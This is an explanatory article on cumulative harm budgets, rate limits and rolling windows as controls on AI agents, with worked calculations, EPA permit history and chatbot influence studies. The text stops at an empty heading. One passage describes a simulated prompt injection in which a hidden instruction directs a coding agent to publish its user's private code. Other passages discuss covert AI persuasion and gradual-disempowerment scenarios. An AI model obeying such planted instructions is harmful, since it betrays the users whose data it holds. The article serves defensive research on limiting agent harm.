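# Cumulative impact budgets and rolling windows as limits on slow, catastrophic accumulation of harm

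## Slow accumulation and the limits meant to stop it

A cumulative impact budget limits the total harm an activity may cause over its whole life. A rolling window limits the total within the most recent period of a set length, such as the last 30 days. Both address a weakness in more familiar limits on single actions or single days, which someone can obey while the harm adds up to a catastrophe. Finance, environmental regulation and data privacy have relied on cumulative limits for decades, and in 2026 researchers published proposals and simulations that apply them to AI systems that act on their own.

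The weakness comes from the difference between a stock and a flow. A stock is a quantity that exists at a given moment, and a flow is the amount added to it or drained from it per unit of time. Government debt is a stock and the yearly deficit is a flow, so a government that runs the same modest deficit every year can still see its debt grow. Standing harm, meaning all the harm that nobody has yet repaired, is a stock, and harm per day is a flow. A catastrophe threshold is the level that the stock of standing harm must never reach, whereas most everyday limits apply to the flow.

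Suppose an operator (the company or person running a group of AI agents) lets the agents cause at most 10 units of lasting loss a day, and the catastrophe threshold is 1,000 units. A unit can stand for anything that does not come back, such as a sum of stolen money or an area of old forest. If the agents cause exactly 10 units every day, the total loss reaches the threshold at the end of day 100 (100 × 10 = 1,000 units) without the agents ever violating the daily limit.

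### The kinds of limit

Five kinds of limit are common in this field, and they differ mainly in when used allowance becomes available again. The figures in the last column are illustrative and use the units of the example above.

| Limit | What it restricts | When the allowance comes back | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action cap | The size of any single action | With the next action | No action may cost more than 1 unit |
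| Rate limit | The amount per unit of time | As time passes | At most 10 units a day |
| Per-period cap | The total within a fixed period | When the next period starts and the count returns to zero | At most 300 units in a calendar month |
| Rolling window | The total within the most recent stretch of a set length, recalculated at every moment | Bit by bit, as old actions drop out of the window | At most 300 units in the last 30 days |
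| Cumulative budget | The total over the whole life of the activity | Never by itself | At most 900 units, ever |

Only the cumulative budget caps the lifetime total. Under the other four limits, the total can exceed any amount if the activity continues long enough.

A cumulative budget needs a ledger, a running record of charges. A charge is the amount by which one action reduces the budget. The budget is only as strict as the rules for refilling it. A reset is any event that restores used budget, whether by schedule, by approval or by a change in what counts. For example, a manager makes a reset by granting the agents another 900 units when the first 900 run out, or by deciding that a certain kind of loss no longer belongs in the ledger.

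### Why AI agents sharpen the problem

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model, usually a language model, to pursue a goal over many steps, choosing each step itself. It affects the world through tool calls, in which the model writes a structured request, such as one to send a payment or delete a file. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. Because software sits between the request and its effect, the tool call is a convenient place to apply a limit.

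Harm can accumulate slowly without any AI, but agents are fast, and an operator can run many of them at once. Fifty agents that each make a tool call every ten seconds make 432,000 calls a day. A clerk who makes 100 decisions a day would need almost twelve years to make that many. If the calls contribute equally to the day's 10 units of loss, each causes about 0.00002 units, and a reviewer who looks at calls one at a time has no reason to stop any of them. Agents can also run through nights and weekends for months, so a deployment routinely reaches day 100.

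### Where the worry comes from

The economist Alfred E. Kahn (1966), in *The tyranny of small decisions*, gave the pattern its best-known name. He began with the end of passenger trains in Ithaca, New York. The trains ran in all weather, but travellers went by car, bus or plane when the weather was good and took the train only when it was bad. Each choice was sensible, but together they left the railway with too little revenue to cover the cost of the service. It withdrew the trains, although nobody had asked the travellers whether they wanted to lose them.

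Kahn argued that if one hundred consumers each choose a small option x, and the market turns these choices into a large decision X = 100x, it does not follow that the same people would have voted for X. In a passage that Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) reproduces, he says the consumer can be "victimized by the narrowness of the contexts in which he exercises ...". If x is one day's 10 units, X is the catastrophe threshold. The parallel is loose because Kahn was writing about preferences and markets, but it suggests that one use of a cumulative budget is to make somebody decide on X explicitly before the small choices begin.

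Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025) brought a similar structure into the debate about AI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent decline in humanity's potential. Under what Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, AI leads to such an outcome through an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system with the wrong goal. Under the accumulative hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions weakens society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse.

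The accumulative pathway starts when many different AI systems each cause local trouble, such as disinformation or lost jobs. The trouble spreads through the parts of the economy, politics or the military that each system touches. Disruptions from different sources then amplify one another. Meanwhile, society becomes less able to correct itself, so each new disruption is more likely to deepen the instability than to pass. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, set in 2040, the trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents, which hits a world already weakened by distrust and unstable markets.

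Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total can change the climate permanently. The comparison fits the 1,000-unit example well. It fits the full hypothesis less well, because there fragility builds up and the point of collapse depends partly on which shock arrives. Kasirzadeh leaves the setting of critical thresholds to other work, but an operator who wants a budget has to set a numerical limit.

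Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, uses financial crises as the model case of this kind of risk. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so there were no failures to prompt stricter rules. The system looked robust, but reserves eventually fell so low that it became fragile.

Vredenburgh also explains why ordinary caution does not catch such cases. Under the precautionary principle, very roughly, a decision-maker should not choose a policy with a high enough likelihood of very serious harm. One more AI deployment adds a tiny risk and has considerable benefits, so the principle permits it. Applied to all deployments together, the principle would probably favour restraint, but it does not determine whether to assess them singly or together. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying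 to Vredenburgh, agree that this is a real obstacle in politics, but they argue that a growing risk must at some point exceed whatever level the principle allows, even if nobody can tell exactly when. Both points seem right. A cumulative budget is one practical response, because it requires assessing the whole series and replaces a vague limit with a definite one, though that limit may be in the wrong place.

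Jan Kulveit and co-authors made a related argument in 2025, which they called "gradual disempowerment". States and economies serve people partly because they depend on people's work. As AI replaces that work, people lose their wages and their part in economic decisions, and AI-generated content comes to steer culture. States that no longer need their citizens' labour have less reason to represent them, and the loss of influence becomes permanent. This can happen without any AI system seizing power, and Kulveit and co-authors hold that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it. The accumulating harm is lost influence, and it is hard to see what unit a budget would measure it in. The argument therefore supports the general worry about slow harm more than any particular budget.

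### The objection that people will react

The most serious objection is that slow harm leaves time to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on Kulveit's argument, contrasts gradual disempowerment with a sudden takeover, where the danger may become apparent only when it is too late. According to the notes, people can learn about a gradual process as it unfolds and use powerful AI to help them deal with it. A member of Kulveit's team replied in *Also very rough response*, a comment thread on the forum LessWrong, that noticing the harm may not be enough. People may knowingly accept wealth now in return for handing control to AI later, and each such bargain pressures others to do the same.

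Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, develops the complaint furthest. He argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit both model feedback that makes the risk worse but leave out feedback that would hold it back. Societies interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight, so a slide into catastrophe without serious opposition would be historically unusual. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and more recently writers' unions have used strikes and bargaining to win rules on the use of AI.

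This description of Kasirzadeh's argument goes a little too far. Her diagram of the accumulative path zigzags to allow for local recoveries, and she lists as an open problem how to identify the point past which corrective feedback can no longer contain the process. But the objection does apply to her conclusion, which assumes that damage outpaces repair without measuring either. Her answer to a related objection, that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, has the same problem. She cites COVID-19 to show how tightly connected the modern world is, but the pandemic is better evidence that shocks travel fast than that their damage is permanent.

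The historical record is not enough to support the critics' argument either. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) grants that aviation, nuclear energy and medicine all developed ways to manage their hazards, but argues that these cases show only that improvement is possible, not that safeguards will be adequate in a particular deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to build society's resilience to AI harms as "uneven and largely untested".

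The objection also depends on people noticing the harm. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, drew on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,200 cases of harm or near misses, and warned that such collections miss many harms because those harms never occur as separate incidents. One of Hoffmann's examples is the effect on education of relying too much on AI. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give the hypothetical case of someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every answer may be kind and within the rules while the series as a whole makes other views harder to consider. Li and colleagues add that repeated use is often beneficial, and argue that a check on single answers could not distinguish a beneficial series from a harmful one.

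Keeping a running total is the obvious remedy, but it may understate the harm. Li and colleagues note that details a user shares for separate tasks can reveal more when combined. The combined harm can therefore exceed the sum of the separate harms. The 1,000-unit example uses simple addition, so it doesn't account for this effect.

It also leaves out repair, and the critics' case on that point depends on the kind of harm. Time to react is very valuable when damage heals or people can undo it. But the operator's 10 units a day are lasting losses. Someone who notices on day 60 can prevent the next day's loss of 10 units but can't recover the 600 already lost.

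## Why rate limits fail when harm persists

Permanent harm, like the operator's 10 units a day, is the extreme case. Much harm is undone over time, as when staff restore deleted files, customers get refunds, or public anger fades. A rate limit can be safe for this kind of harm, and a short calculation shows when.

### How standing harm grows and levels off

Let r be the harm that the agents add per day, and let k be the recovery rate, the share of standing harm that disappears per day. If H is the standing harm, each day adds r to it and removes k × H:

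daily change in H = r − kH

At the start H is zero, so there is nothing to heal and the stock grows by the full r. As the stock grows, the amount that heals each day grows with it, because k applies to a larger quantity. Growth stops when healing equals the inflow, r = kH, which happens at H = r/k. For a stock that starts at zero, the standing harm after t days is

H(t) = (r/k)(1 − e^(−kt))

where e is the constant 2.718. The term e^(−kt) starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0, so H climbs from zero towards r/k, quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

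A rate limit is therefore safe indefinitely only if the rate r is below the recovery rate k times the catastrophe threshold. With a threshold of 1,000 units and 5% recovery a day, the agents could add almost 50 units a day indefinitely. With 0.5% recovery, they could add almost 5. With no recovery, the stock after t days is r × t, so any positive rate eventually reaches the threshold. A stricter limit then only delays the catastrophe. Halving the rate from 10 units a day to 5 moves it from day 100 to day 200.

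The table applies the formula to the running example, with 10 units a day and a threshold of 1,000.

| Recovery per day | Time for half of a loss to heal | Level towards which the stock heads | When it passes 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 days | 200 units | Never |
| 1% | 69 days | 1,000 units | Never, though it comes ever closer |
| 0.9% | 77 days | 1,111 units | About day 256 |
| 0.5% | 139 days | 2,000 units | About day 139 |
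| 0.1% | 693 days | 10,000 units | About day 105 |
| None | Never | No upper limit | Day 100 |

The boundary between safe and unsafe is a recovery rate of 1% a day, and rates well below that delay the catastrophe only slightly. At 0.1% a day, the delay is about five days. An operator whose staff repair some damage every day may still approach the threshold almost as fast as one whose staff repair nothing.

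Early measurements are a poor guide to which row applies. After eight weeks, the stock is 429 units with 1% recovery and 488 units with 0.5%. Harm measurements accurate only to within 15% could not distinguish the two, even though only the second stock ever crosses the threshold, less than three months later. Stopping the inflow for a while and watching how fast the stock drains is usually more informative.

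### Where the simple model is too optimistic

The calculation treats k as a constant, but in Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario k falls because each disruption leaves society less able to correct the next one. The same can happen on a small scale, such as when a support team has so many open cases that it handles each one more slowly.

Suppose the recovery rate is 5% when there is no standing harm and falls in a straight line to zero as the stock of harm, H, approaches 1,000 units. The amount that heals each day is 0.05 × H × (1 − H/1,000), which peaks at 12.5 units when the stock is 500 and falls after that. So the stock can settle only if new harm is added at no more than 12.5 units a day, a quarter of what the constant 5% rate allowed.

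At 10 units a day, the stock settles at 276 units instead of 200. At 13 units a day, it keeps growing and reaches the threshold on about day 549. For about 314 of those days, the stock is between 400 and 600 units and at times grows by only half a unit a day, so anyone watching it could reasonably conclude that it had levelled off.

Even at 10 units a day, the operator is not entirely safe. If an accident pushes the stock past 724 units, healing drops below the daily inflow again and the stock climbs to the threshold, though the agents never exceed their limit. When the stock is at its settled level, an accident of about 450 units is enough to cause this. Such an accident resembles Kasirzadeh's trigger, a shock that a healthier society would have absorbed.

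The inflow, r, can also increase. A limit on each agent lets r rise with the number of agents, and some kinds of harm lead people to do more of whatever caused the harm.

The threshold's position may also be unknown. Suppose the operator thinks that every value between 500 and 1,500 units is equally likely. A stock that settles at 200 is safe because it stays below every possible threshold. One that settles at 800 has a 30% chance of crossing the threshold on its way up, and that chance does not increase once the stock has levelled off. But without recovery, a stock that grows by 10 units a day passes every possible threshold between day 50 and day 150, so only the timing of the catastrophe is uncertain. A limit on the lifetime total lets the operator choose how much risk to accept. A limit of 900 units, if the agents use all of them, carries a 40% chance of catastrophe, and any limit under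 500 carries none.

### The token bucket

Engineers usually implement a rate limit with the token bucket, an algorithm common in computer networks. The bucket holds at most b tokens. New tokens arrive at a steady rate r, and any that do not fit are discarded. Each action uses tokens in proportion to its size, and if the bucket holds too few, the action waits or fails. A quiet spell lets the bucket fill, which permits a later burst of up to b tokens, but the long-run average cannot exceed r.

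Over any period T, actions can use at most b + rT tokens: the b tokens in the bucket at the start plus the rT that arrive during the period. Suppose each token permits one unit of harm, the bucket starts with 50 tokens and 10 more arrive each day. The agents can then cause 60 units of harm in a day, 350 in 30 days and 3,700 in a year. The bound keeps growing as T increases, and if nothing heals, the permitted burst brings the catastrophe forward from day 100 to day 95.

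With 5% recovery, the same bucket is adequate because the standing harm cannot exceed b + r/k, or 250 units. The agents reach that limit by spending tokens as fast as they arrive, which keeps the bucket full while the standing harm climbs to 200, and then spending the whole reserve at once.

The token bucket works well in its original setting because congestion on a network link clears within moments once traffic drops, so the total traffic over a year hardly matters. An operator who applies the same algorithm to leaked records or stolen funds no longer has the fast recovery that made it safe.

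Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose a token bucket for AI agents' permissions in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*. An agent starts with few permissions, and each extra one uses up part of a budget every minute, with more powerful permissions using more. In their worked example, the budget holds 600 units and refills by 5 a minute. When it runs out, the agent loses all its extra permissions, but after two hours without any it has a full budget again. Parkinson and colleagues prove that the agent's use of extra permissions over any period cannot exceed the starting budget, plus the refill rate times the elapsed time, plus any top-ups the owner approves. With their figures and no top-ups, the limit is 7,800 units for the first day and rises by 7,200 with each further day.

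Parkinson and colleagues note that this bound limits exposure, not harm, since an agent can disclose a secret in seconds. In one attack in their illustrative simulation, a hidden instruction tells a coding agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The budget let the agent hold eight private code repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each. A separate, absolute rule prevented publication by forbidding any session from combining untrusted input, private data and a channel to the outside. For permissions whose misuse can't be undone, they recommend either an outright ban or approval of each use. That seems right for single large losses, but approving each use doesn't stop small losses from adding up.

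### Carbon dioxide and methane

The two main greenhouse gases from human activity illustrate both halves of the result. Chemical reactions in the air remove added methane with a lifetime of roughly 12 years, a recovery rate of about 8% a year. If the world emits methane at a constant rate, the extra methane in the air approaches about 12 years' worth of emissions, getting 63% of the way there in the first 12 years and 95% in 36. After that, steady emissions only replace what the reactions destroy, and the warming from methane stays roughly level. If emissions fall by a third, the stock eventually falls by about a third.

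The atmosphere recovers from carbon dioxide emissions at several different rates. Oceans and plants absorb part of each emission within years or decades, but a substantial share stays in the air for centuries, and some for thousands of years. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of each emission never leaves. Then emitting 100 units a year adds at least 20 units a year to the stock, however quickly the other 80 disappear. The resulting warming is roughly proportional to the total carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, so it stops only when net emissions fall to about zero. Climate policy therefore uses a budget for total carbon dioxide emissions, while a limit on the yearly rate makes sense for methane.

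A level stock can still be unsafe if r/k is too high, which is why many climate scientists want deep cuts in methane. Methane is also a mild example of weakening recovery. Most of it disappears by reacting with hydroxyl, a short-lived molecule in the air, and extra methane uses up hydroxyl, so methane lasts longer when there is more of it.

Whether a harm counts as persistent also depends on the period in question. Even methane mostly accumulates over five years, with steady emissions leaving about 4.1 years' worth in the air. Total emissions are therefore a decent guide to the amount in the air for a five-year plan, but a very bad one over a century.

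### Do the effects of AI on people build up or fade?

Few measurements of harm from AI are this good. The most relevant evidence comes from studies of how chatbots change the people who use them, and one field experiment tested slow, hidden influence directly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

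Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely views differ between people), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a two-answer question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments that place people in openly persuasive conversations probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into such a conversation.

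This is good evidence that covert persuasion on one topic does not transform opinions within two months, but weaker evidence about accumulation. The total could be small because the inflow was small, with the topic seldom coming up or the arguments being weak, or because people drifted back to their old view between arguments. With a small inflow and no fading, the effect would keep growing at the same pace and match that of the open conversation after about 85 weeks. With fast fading, it would already have levelled off at about one point. The comparison also slightly favours the open conversation, which came at the end, so part of its 21-point effect would probably have faded later.

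Other experiments show that persuasion by AI does fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o remained after one month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment, in which AI systems and skilled human persuaders argued with people about British policy issues. Of those people, 2,782 rated their views again 5 to 10 months later, most of them near the end of that range. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

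A single recovery rate cannot fit both results. If about 39% of the effect survived each month, only around 0.01% would remain after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14% remained. The mismatch may be partly noise, because the two experiments used different models and participants, and the lasting effect of the AI could be as small as 0.4 points. Still, the pattern looks more like carbon dioxide than methane, with most of the effect disappearing quickly and a small part remaining. If that part lasts, repeated persuasion could add up. But a tenth conversation on the same issue may well move people less than the first, which can't be tested with experiments that have only one conversation per issue.

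Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong effects found in experiments have not appeared in the real world. The covert experiment is consistent with this, since people going about their ordinary business hardly changed their minds. But the absence of strong effects is weak evidence against slow accumulation, because a drift of a point or two would be hard to detect among everything else that moves public opinion.

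#### Attachment

People's attachment to chatbots seems to develop differently from their opinions. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activity to make versions that sought a personal relationship with the user to different degrees. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. In the first session, users rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a scale of 0 to 100, than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points.

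Meanwhile, users' sadness when conversations ended rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster with the relationship-seeking ones. After the month, users of the relationship-seeking versions were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. In a separate study, 1,506 people had only one conversation each, and the relationship-seeking versions made no detectable difference to that inclination a month later. A test of single conversations would therefore have missed the increase, and a company that tracked only users' enjoyment would have seen the effect on enjoyment wear off.

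It is not clear that what accumulated was harm. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when users were about to lose access, and Kirk and colleagues found no discernible effect of relationship-seeking on emotional or social health.

Two other studies support this but do not settle it. In *Tailored to you* (2026), users in every experimental group reported feeling closer to a chatbot over successive sessions and told it more about themselves. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed up 439 users of Character.AI, a service for talking with AI characters. About a quarter had stopped using it, and those who had used it more intensively at the start were more likely to continue. If use creates attachment and attachment leads to more use, the inflow r rises with the stock, and the stock can exceed the level the simple formula predicts. The survey cannot establish that this happens,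 because people with a stronger need for company may have used the service more from the beginning.

#### Skills and loneliness

Evidence on skills is more worrying but also thinner. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people. AI help improved their performance on tasks such as mathematical reasoning, but they then did worse without it and were more likely to give up. Harm can accumulate only if the effect outlasts the help, as it did here, but this does not prove that the effect grows with each use.

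The review *Augmentation or erosion?* identifies only one study with direct evidence of lost skill among doctors. The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres and compared colonoscopies they performed without AI before and after the centres introduced AI assistance for other examinations. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before and 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients or the season could explain some of the drop. If the loss is real, it may be one of the cases where recovery weakens, because doctors regain a skill by practising it and routine AI help leaves them less practice.

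Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, came closest to measuring recovery, because they had people stop using AI. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks, to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day, with a browser extension blocking the main services. The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group, and the gap was 0.16 two weeks after people were free to use AI again. So at least some of any loneliness that AI use had added seems to fade within weeks.

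The benefit was larger for people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, but it did not depend on how many minutes a day they used AI. This weakly suggests tracking total use rather than the daily rate, but Zhao and colleagues could not randomise how long people had had an account, and early adopters may differ from later ones in many ways. The two-week group's lower loneliness at follow-up is also ambiguous. They reported using AI less than the one-day group even after the restriction ended, so the difference may reflect less new harm as much as lasting repair.

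## How rolling windows work and what they leave open

Daily limits are awkward for work that comes in bursts, so organisations often limit the total for a month or a year instead. The simplest such limit is a per-period cap. A cap of 300 units per calendar month allows about the same average as 10 units a day, but it resets at the start of each month. Agents can therefore cause 300 units on 31 January and another 300 on 1 February, a total of 600 in two days, without breaking the cap.

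The gap can add at most one period's allowance. A stretch of 12 months that begins in mid-month touches 13 calendar months and two calendar years, so it can contain 13 months' allowance under a monthly cap or two years' allowance under a yearly cap. The gap matters most when the period is long, or when a sudden burst does more damage than the same harm spread out.

### The algorithm

A rolling window has no such boundary. With a limit of 300 units in 30 days, software goes through four steps before every action:

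1. Drop every charge that is more than 30 days old from the count.
2. Add up the charges that remain.
3. Add the charge for the proposed action.
4. If the result is above 300, refuse the action or make it wait. Otherwise, log the charge with its time and let the action go ahead.

After causing 300 units on 31 January, the agents can cause no more until 2 March, when the whole allowance returns all at once. A token bucket that holds 300 tokens and gains 10 a day has the same long-run average but would allow almost 600 units in 30 days.

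An exact log can become large. The fifty agents from the earlier example make 432,000 calls a day, so a 30-day window would hold about 13 million entries. A common shortcut stores only the total harm for the previous 30-day period and the total so far for the current one. It assumes that the previous period's harm was spread evenly over time. Ten days into the current period, the window still covers the last 20 days of the previous one, so the counter adds two-thirds of the previous total to the current one.

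The assumption fails when the agents' impact is uneven over time. Suppose they caused all 300 units on the last day of the previous period. The counter subtracts 10 units a day even though all 300 are still inside the window, so the agents can cause 10 new units each day. After 29 more days, they have caused 590 units in a single 30-day window. The shortcut prevents 600 units in two days but still allows nearly double the limit within one window.

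Daily totals are a safer compromise. The software stores 31 totals and drops each one only when that entire day is outside the window. It sometimes includes up to an extra day of impact, which makes the limit slightly too strict, but it never counts too little.

### How much harm a window allows

If a rolling window of length W allows at most B units of harm, a period of length T fits inside T/W windows, rounded up to a whole number, each containing at most B units. With a limit of 300 units in 30 days, a year fits inside 13 windows, so the agents can cause at most 3,900 units in a year. Over long periods the average cannot exceed B/W, which is 10 units a day here. For lasting harm, a rolling window has the same defect as a rate limit, because the total can keep growing without limit.

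When harm heals, the window also bounds the standing harm. To see how, divide the past into stretches of length W, counting back from now. The agents caused at most B units in the latest stretch, and at worst none of it has healed yet. They also caused at most B in the stretch before that, but this harm is at least W days old, so no more than a share e^(−kW) of it remains, where k is the recovery rate. For the next stretch back the share is e^(−2kW), and so on. The standing harm can therefore never exceed

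B × (1 + e^(−kW) + e^(−2kW) + …) = B/(1 − e^(−kW))

The agents can get arbitrarily close to this by using the whole allowance at once, waiting W days and repeating. The table compares that pattern with even use and with the worst case under a monthly cap, treating every month as 30 days. Under the monthly cap, the worst moment comes just after two bursts, one on each side of a month's end, when the figure is 300 units higher than under the rolling window.

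| Recovery per day | Even spending of 10 units a day | Worst case, rolling window | Worst case, monthly cap | When repeated bursts under the window pass 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 units | 386 units | 686 units | Never |
| 1% | 1,000 units | 1,157 units | 1,457 units | Day 180 |
| 0.5% | 2,000 units | 2,154 units | 2,454 units | Day 120 |
| None | No upper limit | No upper limit | No upper limit | Day 90 |

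With fast recovery, replacing the monthly cap with a rolling window reduces the worst case by almost half. With 0.5% recovery, it reduces the worst case by only about 12%, and the worst case is far above the threshold under either limit. With no recovery, the agents cause 300 units of harm on each of days 0, 30, 60 and 90. The fourth burst brings the total to 1,200, ten days before harm caused at a steady rate would have reached 1,000.

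Bursts also reduce the safety margin. If recovery weakens as harm builds up, as described earlier, repeated bursts of 300 units push the stock to a peak of about 459. An accident of about 380 units is then enough to start a slide to the threshold, compared with about 450 when the agents cause a steady 10 units a day.

### How long the window should be

W is most usefully compared with the half-life of the harm, the time in which half of it heals. If the window is much shorter than that, most of the harm is still unhealed when it leaves the count, and the window does little more than limit the rate of harm. If the window lasts several half-lives, very little of the harm remains when it leaves the count, so the total inside the window is close to the most unhealed harm there could be.

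An operator who knows the harm's half-life can make a window of any length safe by setting the limit B low enough. The second column of the table gives the limit at which the worst case just reaches a threshold of 1,000 units. The last column covers the case where the operator was wrong and the harm heals half as fast as the operator thought.

| Window length | Limit B | Average allowed per half-life | Worst case if harm heals half as fast |
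|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of a half-life | 159 units | 636 units | 1,917 units |
| 1 half-life | 500 units | 500 units | 1,707 units |
| 2 half-lives | 750 units | 375 units | 1,500 units |
| 3 half-lives | 875 units | 292 units | 1,354 units |
| 4 half-lives | 938 units | 234 units | 1,250 units |

A longer window allows larger bursts but less activity overall. In return, it protects the operator against a bad estimate of the recovery rate, and the chatbot studies show that such estimates can be very bad. A window of two to four half-lives seems reasonable, with B well below the figure in the table. For harm that heals at 5% a day, that is 28 to 55 days, so a 30-day window is just long enough. At 0.5% a day, even two half-lives take about nine months.

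No rolling window is long enough to account for harm that never heals. After 30 days without new harm, the total in a 30-day window is zero even if 300 units of permanent damage remain. The same problem develops more slowly when only part of the harm is permanent. Suppose a burst of 300 units occurs every 30 days, starting on day 0, and 20% of each burst is permanent while the rest heals at 5% a day. The healing part stays below about 309 units, but each burst adds 60 permanent units, and the twelfth burst, on day 330, takes the total remaining damage past 1,000 units.

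### Twelve-month limits on air pollution

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has dealt with these choices for decades. Under the Clean Air Act, a new plant needs a demanding review before construction if it is a "major" source of pollution. That status depends on its potential to emit, meaning the most it could release at full capacity for all 8,760 hours of the year, unless enforceable limits hold it below that. Owners can therefore avoid the review by accepting limits on fuel or running hours. In Marketplace's *Proposed EPA rollbacks could nix public comment requirements for data centers* (2026), Amanda Garcia, an attorney at the Southern Environmental Law Center, explains that many data centres and even some power plants do this, though they can still have a major effect on people nearby.

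EPA officials have resisted yearly limits since at least 1986, even though the thresholds for major sources are yearly. In EPA's *Time Frames for Determination of Applicability to New Source Review* (1986), the enforcement official Edward Reich wrote that one month was generally the longest acceptable period. Before the agency could order a plant to comply or take it to court, it had to issue a notice of violation, and the violation had to continue for another 30 days. With an annual average, officials might have to wait a long time to establish a violation. A plant that could not work within monthly limits, for example because its production was seasonal, could use a rolling year, in which it had to comply over every run of 365 consecutive days.

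Hunt and Seitz (1989), in *Guidance on Limiting Potential to Emit in New Source Permitting*, expanded this into a fuller policy. Limits should cover the shortest practical period, generally no more than a month. Longer limits must roll at least monthly and cannot cover more than a year. A calendar-year limit never qualifies. In one example, limiting a boiler to 8,000 hours of operation a year does not make it a minor source, but limiting it to 666 hours a month would, even though the yearly totals are almost the same.

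EPA thus accepts a fixed month but rejects a fixed year. There is good reason for this, because against a yearly threshold, a monthly cap can let through one extra month's allowance at the boundary between periods, while a calendar-year cap can let through a whole extra year's.

Hunt and Seitz reserved longer rolling limits for plants whose production varies both substantially and unpredictably, such as those with emergency boilers. Rasnic (1992), in *Use of Long Term Rolling Averages to Limit Potential to Emit*, applied the test to nine types of source. An emergency standby unit was the classic case for a long window. A printing press with a rush of Christmas card orders probably did not qualify, because its owner could predict the rush. Rasnic suggested that regulators could give such a press higher monthly limits in the busy season and lower ones for the rest of the year. Seasonal limits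 would also suit an operator whose agents process tax returns every spring.

A new plant has no history, so its window is empty and it can use the whole year's allowance at once. To address this, Rasnic considered it reasonable to add interim limits for the first year, and noted that some plants had proposed starting the count with data from the year before. A new group of AI agents also starts with an empty window, as does an old group after a restart that clears its log.

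#### What the guidance means for software

EPA's distrust of long periods is compatible with the case for windows of several half-lives, because the two address different problems. A long window still counts old harm, while a short one reveals a fault sooner. Suppose the window is empty when a fault makes the agents start causing 100 units of harm a day. A limit of 300 units in 30 days stops them after three days. A limit of 3,650 units in 365 days allows the same average of 10 units a day, but would let the agents continue for 36 days.

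Part of EPA's reasoning does not carry over to AI agents. An inspector reviews records after the pollution has happened and then has to go through a legal procedure, whereas software that checks each tool call can refuse it in advance, without that delay. But the software can refuse only what it can count, and EPA had trouble with counting too. Hunt and Seitz relied on a case against the wood-products company Louisiana-Pacific, whose permit capped its emissions at 78 tons of carbon monoxide and 101.5 tons of volatile organic compounds a year. The judge held that such blanket caps did not limit the plant's potential to emit, because regulators would find them virtually impossible to verify, while they could check hours of operation and fuel against ordinary business records.

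Hunt and Seitz also warned about limits that the owner doesn't intend to keep, such as a permit for only 240 hours a year for an electricity generator designed to run almost continuously. An owner might apply for such a permit to start building without the full review, then ask for a looser limit later. EPA treats a permit obtained this way as void from the beginning, and looks for evidence of the owner's intent in loan applications and sales forecasts.

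These memos are old, and their current status is a little uncertain. EPA's *Limiting Potential to Emit (PTE) & Synthetic Minor Sources*, an index last updated in March 2026, still lists all three but warns that a listed document may not reflect the agency's current views. National Law Review's *What's New in New Source Review?* (2026) describes many recent changes to air permits, but none to this guidance.

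### Stacked windows

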